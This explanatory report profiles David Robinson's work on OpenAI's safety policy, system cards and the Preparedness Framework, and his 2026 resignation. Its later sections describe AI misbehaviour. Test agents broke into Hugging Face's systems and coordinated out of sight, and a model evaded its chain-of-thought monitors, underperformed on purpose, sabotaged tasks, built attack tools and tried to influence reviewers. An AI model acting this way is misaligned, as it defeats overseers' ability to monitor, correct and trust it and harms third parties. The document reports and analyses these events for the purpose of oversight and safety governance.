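# David Robinson at OpenAI: his policy work, public statements and resignation

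## Who David Robinson is and what he did at OpenAI

David G. Robinson is a lawyer by training who studies how institutions govern software that makes important decisions about people. He worked at OpenAI from May 2023 until autumn 2026. On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not being "nearly careful enough", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

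Robinson's departure drew notice partly because he had written a book on how the public can help govern an algorithm before joining a company that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Matias (2026), a researcher and friend of Robinson's, called him one of the "most principled, and most pragmatic people I know" and urged readers to act on his decision to leave. Josh Marshall, who had no such tie, valued him as a witness from outside the Silicon Valley world in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026). By Marshall's account, Robinson arrived in 2023 sceptical of both the industry's triumphalism and its predictions of doom, and left unable to rule out the arguments for catastrophic risk. Marshall also cautioned that three years inside a company can leave a person with some of its assumptions.

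Robinson holds degrees from Princeton, Oxford and Yale Law School, according to The Org's *David Robinson*, a third-party career profile. He was associate director of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and in Washington he co-founded and led Upturn, a non-profit that gives civil rights organisations technical expertise. He was also an adjunct professor at Georgetown Law. He was a visiting scientist at Cornell from 2018 to 2021, then held a visiting post at Berkeley and joined the faculty of Apple University, Apple's internal school. The Org also lists a brief consultancy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *David G. Robinson* confirms his roles at Upturn, Cornell, Berkeley and Apple. The Org's profile is the source for the Princeton and White House posts.

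### *Voices in the Code* and the kidney algorithm

Robinson taught a seminar at Georgetown called "Governing Automated Decisions". Most of its cases were failures in which judges and other officials relied on software they did not understand, and some of the software's advice was biased or wrong. A couple of students then brought him a case they thought had gone relatively well, the system for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. He tells the story in *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, an interview with his publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation. For *Voices in the Code* (2022), Robinson used interviews with the people involved, unpublished archives and the scholarly literature to reconstruct how that system was made.

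Some 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney. When one becomes available, software ranks the candidates, and the kidney is offered to each in turn. Blood type, immune compatibility and distance narrow the list, but far more patients could benefit from a given kidney than can receive it. Congress has asked for "medical criteria", but medicine alone cannot determine whether a young patient with decades to gain should come before an older one. Robinson regards that as a moral question, and he starts from the democratic principle that people who must live under a rule should have a voice in setting it. He calls numerical scores a "moral anesthetic" because they can hide the fact that anyone has made a moral choice. He does not simply condemn them, though, because somebody has to choose, no choice will honour every value, and a score at least lets people act.

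Laypeople were involved in this kind of rationing long before software was. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, made a Teflon tube that could stay in a patient's arm, so that the same person could have dialysis repeatedly. He had four machines and far more dying patients than they could treat. He reasoned that doctors were experts on medicine but not the only people fit to make ethical decisions, so with the local medical society's help his team formed a committee of ordinary citizens, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, to choose who would live. The public recoiled when it learned of this. The committee had no clear rules, press reports suggested that it favoured male breadwinners with families, and it soon shut down. In the early 1970s Congress removed the need to choose by paying for dialysis for everyone who needed it. A decade later the drug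 cyclosporine, which stops the immune system from attacking a transplanted organ, made transplants between strangers possible, and kidneys then had to be rationed.

The redesign at the centre of the book ran from about 2004 to 2014. The first idea was to maximise the total benefit from the supply of organs by offering each kidney to the candidate expected to gain the most extra years of life. Many doctors liked this because it counts a year of life the same whoever lives it. Followed strictly, however, the rule would have sent kidneys to the young and shut out many older candidates. It would also have penalised people for the care they had missed. Robinson puts the rate of kidney failure among African Americans at three or four times the rate among white Americans, and he attributes the gap to unequal access to care and to conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes.

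The planners dropped the proposal after people objected at public meetings that it was unfair. They settled on a compromise in which the youngest and healthiest kidneys go to the youngest and healthiest recipients, while everyone on the waiting list keeps a chance of getting an organ. The new algorithm took effect on 4 December 2014, according to the notice for a talk Robinson gave at the research institute Data & Society. Robinson describes success in a democracy as "a hot mess that gets us to a mutually tolerable compromise", which people can later return to and improve. The case shows that patients and other non-experts can take a useful part in designing a technical system, which many people doubt. A single case cannot prove that the meetings were decisive, or that officials would have kept the life-years formula without them.

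Robinson groups the remedies that scholars and policymakers propose for high-stakes software into four tools, all of which the transplant community had used for years. Public participation gives the people affected by a system a say in its design, as the kidney meetings did. It takes time, about a decade in this case. Transparency means that outsiders can see what the system is doing, and Robinson thinks releasing source code does not achieve this. Patients with no medical training need plain language and clear pictures to join the argument. Experts have to produce these, and choosing what to describe and how gives them power over the debate. Robinson acknowledges this risk but sees no way to avoid it, since nobody can be an expert in everything.

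Forecasting means working out a system's consequences before anyone adopts it, and policymakers often call the result an impact statement. When a central source publishes forecasts, patient groups don't each have to do their own analysis, but the forecasts are only as good as the forecaster's incentive to be honest about drawbacks. Auditing means checking a system already in use, and it needs an institution to carry it out. In organ transplantation, one organisation runs the allocation and a separate one, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, analyses the outcomes. Robinson compares this to financial auditing, where people should not check their own work.

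Federal authorities grade transplant centres on their results and can close poor performers. This is a good check, but it gives centres a reason to turn away patients who live far from the hospital or have nobody at home to help with recovery. Robinson heard one surgeon tell a meeting, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world". Patients turned away for these reasons never reach the waiting list, so refining the algorithm won't help them.

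This points to the limit of all four tools that troubles Robinson most. Careful work on one piece of software draws attention away from everything around it. He borrows an example from the scholar Virginia Eubanks, in which a fairer algorithm for allocating shelter to homeless people in Los Angeles does not add any beds. In kidney care, the equivalent was a federal rule on funding for medicines. When Robinson gave the interview, the government paid for dialysis indefinitely but for only three years of the drugs that protect a transplant. Some patients of modest means then lost the drugs, lost the kidney and went back on the waiting list, even though the drugs cost less than dialysis.

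### From policy planning to safety transparency

According to The Org, Robinson joined OpenAI in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. He worked first on the Global Affairs team, where he "originated the Policy Planning function", as his speaker biography in Harvard Law School's *A Book Talk with OpenAI’s David Robinson* (2025) puts it. Policy planning means settling an organisation's longer-term positions on rules and governance, as distinct from lobbying for them. Speakers usually supply or approve their own biographies, so this is good evidence that he started the function. It is weaker evidence that he held the title "head of policy planning", which neither Harvard nor The Org gives him. That phrase is best read as a loose description of his job.

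By the time of the Harvard talk on 4 March 2025, he had moved to Safety Systems, the part of OpenAI that handles safety tests, safeguards, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and deployment decisions. Robinson led its transparency work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The best-known product of that work is the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. Reuters reported that Robinson oversaw the system cards for 12 frontier-model launches.

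OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* gives a fair idea of what such work involves. The editor finds the narrative thread in complicated technical material, decides which details matter and which caveats to emphasise, and manages a system card from start to publication. The editor works with researchers, red-teamers, lawyers, communications staff and product marketing, and OpenAI's careers page lists the post under "Marketing". Robinson's *Voices in the Code* describes experts in a similar position, who explain a system in plain language and gain influence by doing so. The editor also works in the same division as the people who test the models and help decide on their release, whereas in the kidney system a separate body does the checking. By the standards of Robinson's book, a system card is therefore a form of transparency but falls short of an audit.

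Robinson also helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level requires. OpenAI (2023) issued the first version in December 2023 and credited its safety improvements to experience with "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems in steps and improving safeguards as problems appear. Robinson came to reject this approach, and on leaving he wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted from TechCrunch in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

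Robinson resigned in late September 2026. Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet relaying other media on 3 October, put the resignation in the previous week. That date is consistent with Robinson's statement that he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, since May 2023 to September 2026 is slightly less than that. He also counted himself "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", which indicates how recently most of its staff joined.

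Robinson led the team that explained OpenAI's safety work, though some headlines could suggest that he ran the safety work itself. Sputnik called him "Safety Head", and NPR's Simon (2026) called him a "safety lead" in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. As Talking Points Memo pointed out, he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. His team worked between the people building the models and the interested public, which gave him a close view of how launches ran and what the company chose to disclose. He is a less direct witness to whether a particular technical safeguard works than the engineers who built it.

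### Who else shaped OpenAI's policy positions

Robinson started policy planning at OpenAI, but the company divides its policy work among several teams, and other people have led most of them. Chris Lehane has led Global Affairs. Its Policy Development and Operations team tracks proposed laws around the world and leads the drafting of the company's positions on them, according to another OpenAI job advertisement, *Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs*. Morgan Dwyer, the Head of Policy Operations, leads "the development and coordination of the company's public policy positions", according to SERC's *Biography*. She came to OpenAI from the US government, where she had been chief strategy officer of the CHIPS semiconductor programme and had worked on national security at the White House science office. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, oversees policy, legal affairs and risk, according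 to Stanford Law School's *Jason Kwon*.

Policy research had its own leader, Brundage, whose time at OpenAI overlapped with Robinson's. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he spent more than six years at the company and became Head of Policy Research, then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the broadly capable AI that OpenAI aims to build.

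The latest arrival was Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who announced his move in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. From 6 July 2026 he was to head Strategic Futures, a small new team reporting to Kwon. It covers catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement (AI systems that help to build better AI systems), effects on the labour market, and relations between the leading AI companies and governments. The team works on proposals for legislation and on OpenAI's internal governance, so its purpose is close to that of Robinson's policy planning. Ball joined less than three months before Robinson left.

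Ball's terms of employment make attribution harder still. He kept the right to disagree with OpenAI publicly, and no one at the company approves what he writes in the newsletter. Kwon seemed content with this, calling the prospect of disagreement "a good thing" in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. Ball's essays are therefore not statements of company policy, and a company policy does not necessarily reflect Robinson's views.

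OpenAI (2026) published its public policy agenda on 3 June 2026 under the heading of Global Affairs. By then Robinson had been on Safety Systems for at least fifteen months. He may have commented on a draft, but it would take a byline, a credit or his own word to establish that he helped write it.

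## The policies he helped write and defend while at OpenAI

At OpenAI, Robinson worked on both the company's written policies on dangerous capabilities and the reports released with each model. While he was there, the company defined in advance what would count as dangerous, tested its models against those thresholds and published the results. The best argument for this method is that once a threshold is published, managers who dislike a test result cannot quietly change the threshold, and outsiders can compare what the company does with what it promised.

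### Rules for AI agents

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., December 2023) proposed ground rules for AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little direct supervision. Robinson is the last of sixteen authors on the byline, and OpenAI's web page for the paper lists him as a contributing author, but neither shows which parts he wrote. The first author, Yonadav Shavit, belonged to the policy planning team and presented the work to OpenAI's online forum in *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems* (2024).

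The paper starts with the problem of assigning blame when an AI agent causes harm. In its example, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained the model better, the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have kept control of the money, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues wanted at least one person or company to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. They argued that society needs to agree on baseline practices so that it can tell who fell short of them.

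They suggested seven practices:

- testing whether an agent is suitable for its task
- limiting what it may do and requiring human approval for important actions
- giving it cautious defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money
- showing users its reasoning and actions
- monitoring it automatically with a second AI system
- making it possible to trace an agent to the person behind it
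- keeping the ability to switch it off

Human approval suits decisions where even a small chance of error is too much, such as a large, irreversible payment. It only helps if the person understands what they are approving. Someone who has to approve many actions quickly will do so without checking them, and Shavit and colleagues worried that approval would become a "rubber stamp". They also suggested that agents stop periodically until a person reauthorises them, and that some actions, perhaps including the control of weapons, be banned altogether. Even a firm ban can fail, because an agent allowed to send email could persuade a person to do the forbidden thing for it. They added that existing sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers run risky software, might not contain highly capable agents. This concern was borne out in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity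 test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Nobody has time to read everything an agent does, so in monitoring, a second AI system checks the agent's reasoning and actions against the user's goals. Using the same model for both may double the cost of running the agent. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss things, and companies competing on price have a reason to skimp. A malicious instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack the monitor that reads it.

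OpenAI described its own version in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators. If a breach of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. It also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The company extended the coverage after a break-in, more than two and a half years after the idea had appeared in print.

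Switching an agent off is the crudest of the seven practices, and Shavit and colleagues called it a critical backstop. A user should be able to end a run altogether or halt one kind of action, for instance by withdrawing access to financial accounts. An agent should also prepare a fallback, because a sudden stop can do damage. If it is stopped after sending two of five meeting invitations, for example, an automatic notice could tell those two people not to expect a meeting. The agent must not be able to block its own shutdown, and the user must also be able to stop any other agents it has started. If the user can't or won't act, the company deploying the agent or the data centre's operator could stop it, perhaps with automatic triggers like those stock exchanges use when prices plunge.

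Part of this is now in OpenAI's products. When the company's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, its coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. If an outside developer is using the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In November 2026, after Robinson had left, OpenAI announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page.

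Shavit and colleagues wrote that the practices were insufficient even for the systems of 2023, let alone for catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and they listed open questions after each practice. "AI developers cannot answer these questions alone, nor should they", they wrote, and OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on the subject.

### The Preparedness Framework

Unlike the agents paper, which made suggestions to the whole industry, the Preparedness Framework is a set of commitments by OpenAI alone. The current text appears to be version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. It credits no authors, so the text doesn't show how much of it is Robinson's work.

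On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it said it would "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No version 3 seems to have followed.

The framework covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to such harm, if tests can measure it, and if the danger would be new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories of capability currently qualify, and each has two thresholds.

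| Category | High | What OpenAI requires at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls, plus protection against misuse before outside release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention |
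| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | The same, plus protection against the model's own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
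| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

In every category, reaching the Critical level means OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company also keeps a watch list of capabilities that do not yet meet its criteria, including sandbagging, where a model performs differently under test than in real use, and the ability to survive and replicate without human help.

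OpenAI begins its launch procedure by running automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the tests leave doubt, the company can commission a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. Staff put the findings in a Capabilities Report. For a model that crosses a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report that lists how harm could occur, the protection against each kind, the evidence that it works, and the remaining risk.

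Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The chief executive also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

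### Biology in 2025, cybersecurity in 2026

In June 2025, as its models neared the High threshold in biology, OpenAI set out steps to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls, according to its August 2026 notice. The following month it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice the kind of help the threshold describes. The framework allows this because the advisory group weighs all the evidence and does not have to wait for a test score to reach a set level. The High label required OpenAI to have its security controls and misuse protections ready before release.

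OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model at the Critical level, which it reached in cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On that test, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the computer's browser opened a web file.

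OpenAI then had to show that it could contain such a model. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Other safeguards, such as classifiers and account monitoring, still had to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse. The company also imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident by planting tempting targets around a very hard task. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after the targets in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

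The framework did slow OpenAI down. After the break-in, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Both delays risked putting OpenAI behind its competitors, and they are the best evidence that the framework's thresholds affect what the company does.

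The same episode shows how loosely the rules bind OpenAI. In Version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it appears not to have done so. The document gives examples of safeguards for High but none for Critical, so OpenAI worked out what the Critical safeguards should be while the first Critical model was already in development. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls, and whether that counts as halting "further development" is debatable. Outsiders can debate it only because OpenAI published the rule, which is a point in favour of publishing such rules even where the company fell short of them.

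### The launch safety reports

Accounts of Robinson's part in the 12 system cards differ slightly. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes him as their author. Bot Mutiny more cautiously cites Robinson's own statement that he led the writing. "Led" also fits better because many specialists contribute to a card.

Under the framework, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked category and its reasons for deploying the model. For a model beyond High, it also commits to describing the safeguards. It may redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property. The intended readers are the public, governments and other AI companies, whose trust OpenAI says it needs. These groups want different things from a card, and the company now puts a short summary before the technical detail.

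Astra's card came out in Robinson's last month at the company, so it may be one of his twelve, though nothing confirms this. Most of the seven points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) are favourable. Astra is harder to trick than Sol, stays within its instructions more reliably, and drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The fifth point, which is unfavourable, is that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting. OpenAI's monitors depend heavily on reading that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

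A company that wanted only good publicity would have left this finding out. OpenAI released Astra even though the finding weakens the main check on the model's behaviour. OpenAI reasoned that the evasion occurred mostly when testers asked for it and that Astra breaks rules less often overall. Readers of the card can follow this reasoning and disagree with it, but they cannot repeat the tests.

OpenAI also updates the cards after launch. According to the dated log in the full card (OpenAI, 2026), it added results from updated alignment tests on 22 September. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

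### The critics and OpenAI's answers

The most common complaint is that OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether it has passed. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch found version 2 clearer than version 1 and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but called it "underspecified and totally inadequate". It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that a safeguard works. This is a fair reading of "sufficiently minimize", which the framework does not quantify.

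When OpenAI published version 2, it did not name the members of the advisory group that did the judging, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, and this secrecy made matters worse. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell, even from inside, what the company had promised.

OpenAI responds that it has checks on itself. The board can overrule the chief executive, any employee can report a suspected violation, and staff can ask for a summary of test results and recommendations. OpenAI also promises outside testing, but only when it thinks a launch warrants it and a suitable tester is available. The law now provides some of the pressure that was missing. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of safety practices that it provides under the European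 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document also addresses California's law on frontier AI. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy wherever it goes further than those rules.

Other critics think version 2 lowered the standard for release. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but would now release a "high risk" one with suitable precautions. OpenAI replied in its change log that the low and medium levels had played no practical part in its work. It also called its earlier method of measuring safeguards flawed, because staff just reran the capability tests on the protected model. The new method examines each safeguard separately. This may be better engineering, but few outsiders can check the judgement that has replaced a limit anyone could understand.

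OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs or actions on a large scale. It argued that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and that it could deal with the risk by banning political campaigning, setting rules for model behaviour and investigating misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he noted that version 1 of the framework had defined a Critical level of persuasion, strong enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He accepted that society must help to respond, but thought OpenAI should still track the risk.

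The clause on rivals drew the most attention. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) took this as a sign of commercial pressure to deploy quickly. The rationale is that withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm once it is available elsewhere. To relax its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival.

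The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it is a weak safeguard. If every company promises only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. The duty to announce the change is more useful, since it would at least expose the decision to criticism when it happened.

Critics have complained when OpenAI published system cards late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying that it was not a frontier model. The framework partly supports that answer, because it promises publication for "major deployments" and lets OpenAI decide which deployments are major. It also sets no deadline, which is a serious gap for people trying to judge a model before they rely on it, because a card could appear weeks after launch without breaking any written rule.

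OpenAI has begun to accept that launch-time reports are not enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its model was the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but it described this as an aspiration. The post appeared around the time Robinson resigned.

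### What Robinson said in public

The defence of the Preparedness Framework given here comes from OpenAI's documents, and Robinson should not be credited with every argument in them. His March 2025 Harvard book talk on *Voices in the Code* and his September 2026 notice seeking a safety transparency editor for his team are poor evidence of what he thought of the framework at the time.

Former colleagues have described limits on what OpenAI's staff could publish. Brundage, a lead author of the agents paper, cited these limits as one of his reasons for leaving. He thought it reasonable for a company to review some publications and had helped write OpenAI's policies on this, but he came to find the restrictions excessive. Fortune (2024), in an article that drew on former employee Daniel Kokotajlo, reported that the company's lobbying side influenced what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did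 not respond to Fortune's request for comment. It is unknown whether Robinson ever had Dean Ball's freedom to publish without approval.

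## His case, on resigning, that trial and error is no longer safe

Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic* is mainly an argument about method. He granted that OpenAI had thrived on iterative deployment, but thought the practice became unsafe as systems grew more powerful. Within a week he had also spoken to Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* and Scott Simon of NPR. The most detailed summary of the essay is 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese-language article that mixes Robinson's claims with its own commentary. The article is useful for understanding his reasoning but conveys his tone poorly.

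### The argument, step by step

A company that finds problems by putting systems into use will have occasional failures, because it learns what to fix from them. This premise is nearly true by definition, and OpenAI could accept it. Industries that plan everything in advance also have accidents, so the important questions are how often failures happen and how bad they are.

Robinson wrote that the scale of the failures "is growing as systems get more capable", in a passage that Bot Mutiny took from TechCrunch. An agent that can run programs and reach other computers can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot that only writes text does harm through the person who reads it.

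His argument depends mostly on his next claim, that nobody can put right a large enough failure afterwards. Trial and error works only if people can still correct the error. Robinson cited Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who helped to invent the method of training models on human feedback. On 9 September Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on safety decisions. By 新智元's account, Christiano had written that the rapid acceleration of AI carried a real risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future. This is one expert's judgement, but OpenAI's foundation gave him a part in overseeing safety, so the company cannot easily dismiss it.

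Robinson concluded from these premises that AI companies should work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*), so that one person pressing the wrong button is not enough to cause a disaster.

### Why he thought OpenAI would not change by itself

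Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with hands-on experience of keeping aircraft safe, running a reactor without a meltdown or helping a financial system grow without collapsing. He wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). His claim covers only the people he met, and OpenAI could rebut it by naming someone with that background.

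He blamed the pace of work rather than his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working. Staff who were always preparing for the next launch rarely had a chance to consider large changes. The News International took his point to be that OpenAI's problem is its culture and not a missing rule. That reading fits his history, because 新智元 reports that he wrote that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. If so, he was partly criticising the limits of his own work, since a framework can require a safeguard before launch but cannot give people the months they might need to rethink how the company trains its models.

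Robinson also doubted the tests behind the safety reports he had supervised. A model may notice that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, so a high score doesn't establish how it will act in ordinary use. OpenAI's Astra shows that bad behavior in a test can be hard to interpret too. When Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra a cybersecurity test, the model exceeded its instructions and mounted an attack, according to 新智元. It developed attack tools in 38.8% of runs and tried to influence human reviewers in 24.6%. In its written reasoning, Astra often described the environment as simulated. It may have misbehaved because it thought nothing real was at stake, or it may have been willing to do the same outside the test.

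OpenAI's own test with planted targets had given a much more reassuring result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded that good behaviour could not show whether Astra was aligned, because the model was too aware of being evaluated and the time for testing was too short.

He proposed that AI companies borrow safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. He also proposed that, before building much stronger systems, they develop the science to verify that a model makes safe choices when nobody is watching. Companies could start borrowing practices at once, but nobody knows when the research would be finished, so the second proposal, taken literally, would mean an open-ended halt to large increases in capability.

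Robinson thought pressure would have to come from outside OpenAI because its staff had so little room to change course. Talking Points Memo reported that he told Klein government regulation was necessary. Matias, too, took the resignation as a sign that the problem was "too endemic to solve from the inside".

Robinson also objected in the essay to a future that some enthusiasts for superintelligence imagine as good, in which machines look at New York or Chicago as people look at an anthill. He did not want his children to live in that world and doubted that other people wanted it either. Better engineering would not answer this objection, because even a perfectly reliable machine could serve a future that most people would reject.

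### How his view of catastrophic risk changed

In Talking Points Memo, Josh Marshall concluded from the Klein interview that by 2026 Robinson could no longer rule out the arguments for catastrophic risk that he had doubted in 2023. That is a modest change of mind, but it is enough for Robinson's case, since even a small chance of an irreversible disaster can justify expensive precautions. How much to spend depends on how small the chance is, and Robinson's evidence does not provide a figure.

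Robinson acknowledged that public resignations from AI companies had become something of a cliché. On 10 October he repeated to Simon on NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI.

### The break-in and the late shutdown

Robinson's main example was the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It also paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

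The incident supports Robinson's claim that failures are growing, since a model under test harmed another company, a far more serious problem than a bad answer in a chat window. It supports his claim about irreversible failure less well, because people discovered the break-in, investigated it and changed the safeguards, and the damage fell far below what OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm.

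It also happened during testing inside the company's own research systems, before any public release, so more gradual releases would not have prevented it. Robinson's example therefore counts less against releasing products gradually than against running powerful agents in an environment that had not been proved secure. That makes the nuclear comparison more apt, because a nuclear plant's safety rules cover how operators run the plant, not only what it sells.

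Planning might have helped, since the 2023 agents paper had predicted that sandboxes would be weak. California sued OpenAI in November, and a central allegation is that the attack was a predictable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. No court has ruled on that allegation yet.

OpenAI strengthened its security after the break-in, but its defences soon failed again. According to 新智元's retelling of the essay, a monitor raised an alarm about a model in training, but the system did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm was already in force, the response took five times as long as allowed.

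The late shutdown is the better of Robinson's two examples for making the case to borrow from other industries. The detector worked, but the link between the alarm and the off switch failed. Nuclear engineers solved a similar problem long ago with reactors that shut down automatically when instruments detect a dangerous condition. OpenAI could adopt the same principle without any new science of machine behaviour, though false alarms would interrupt some expensive training runs.

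Robinson noted that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had switched off some of its guardrails through a configuration error. This extends his warning beyond OpenAI but slightly weakens his headline. If a company with a different culture makes similar mistakes, competition or the difficulty of the work may explain them just as well as anything peculiar to OpenAI.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not publish a point-by-point answer. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. Constantin reported that it was also making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

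The first three measures respond to the kind of failure Robinson described, but not to his complaints about the pace of launches or the lack of staff from high-hazard industries. The promise about capability comes closer to his position because it implies that OpenAI would slow down if safety work fell behind. But OpenAI would still judge when that had happened, which is why Robinson wanted outside pressure.

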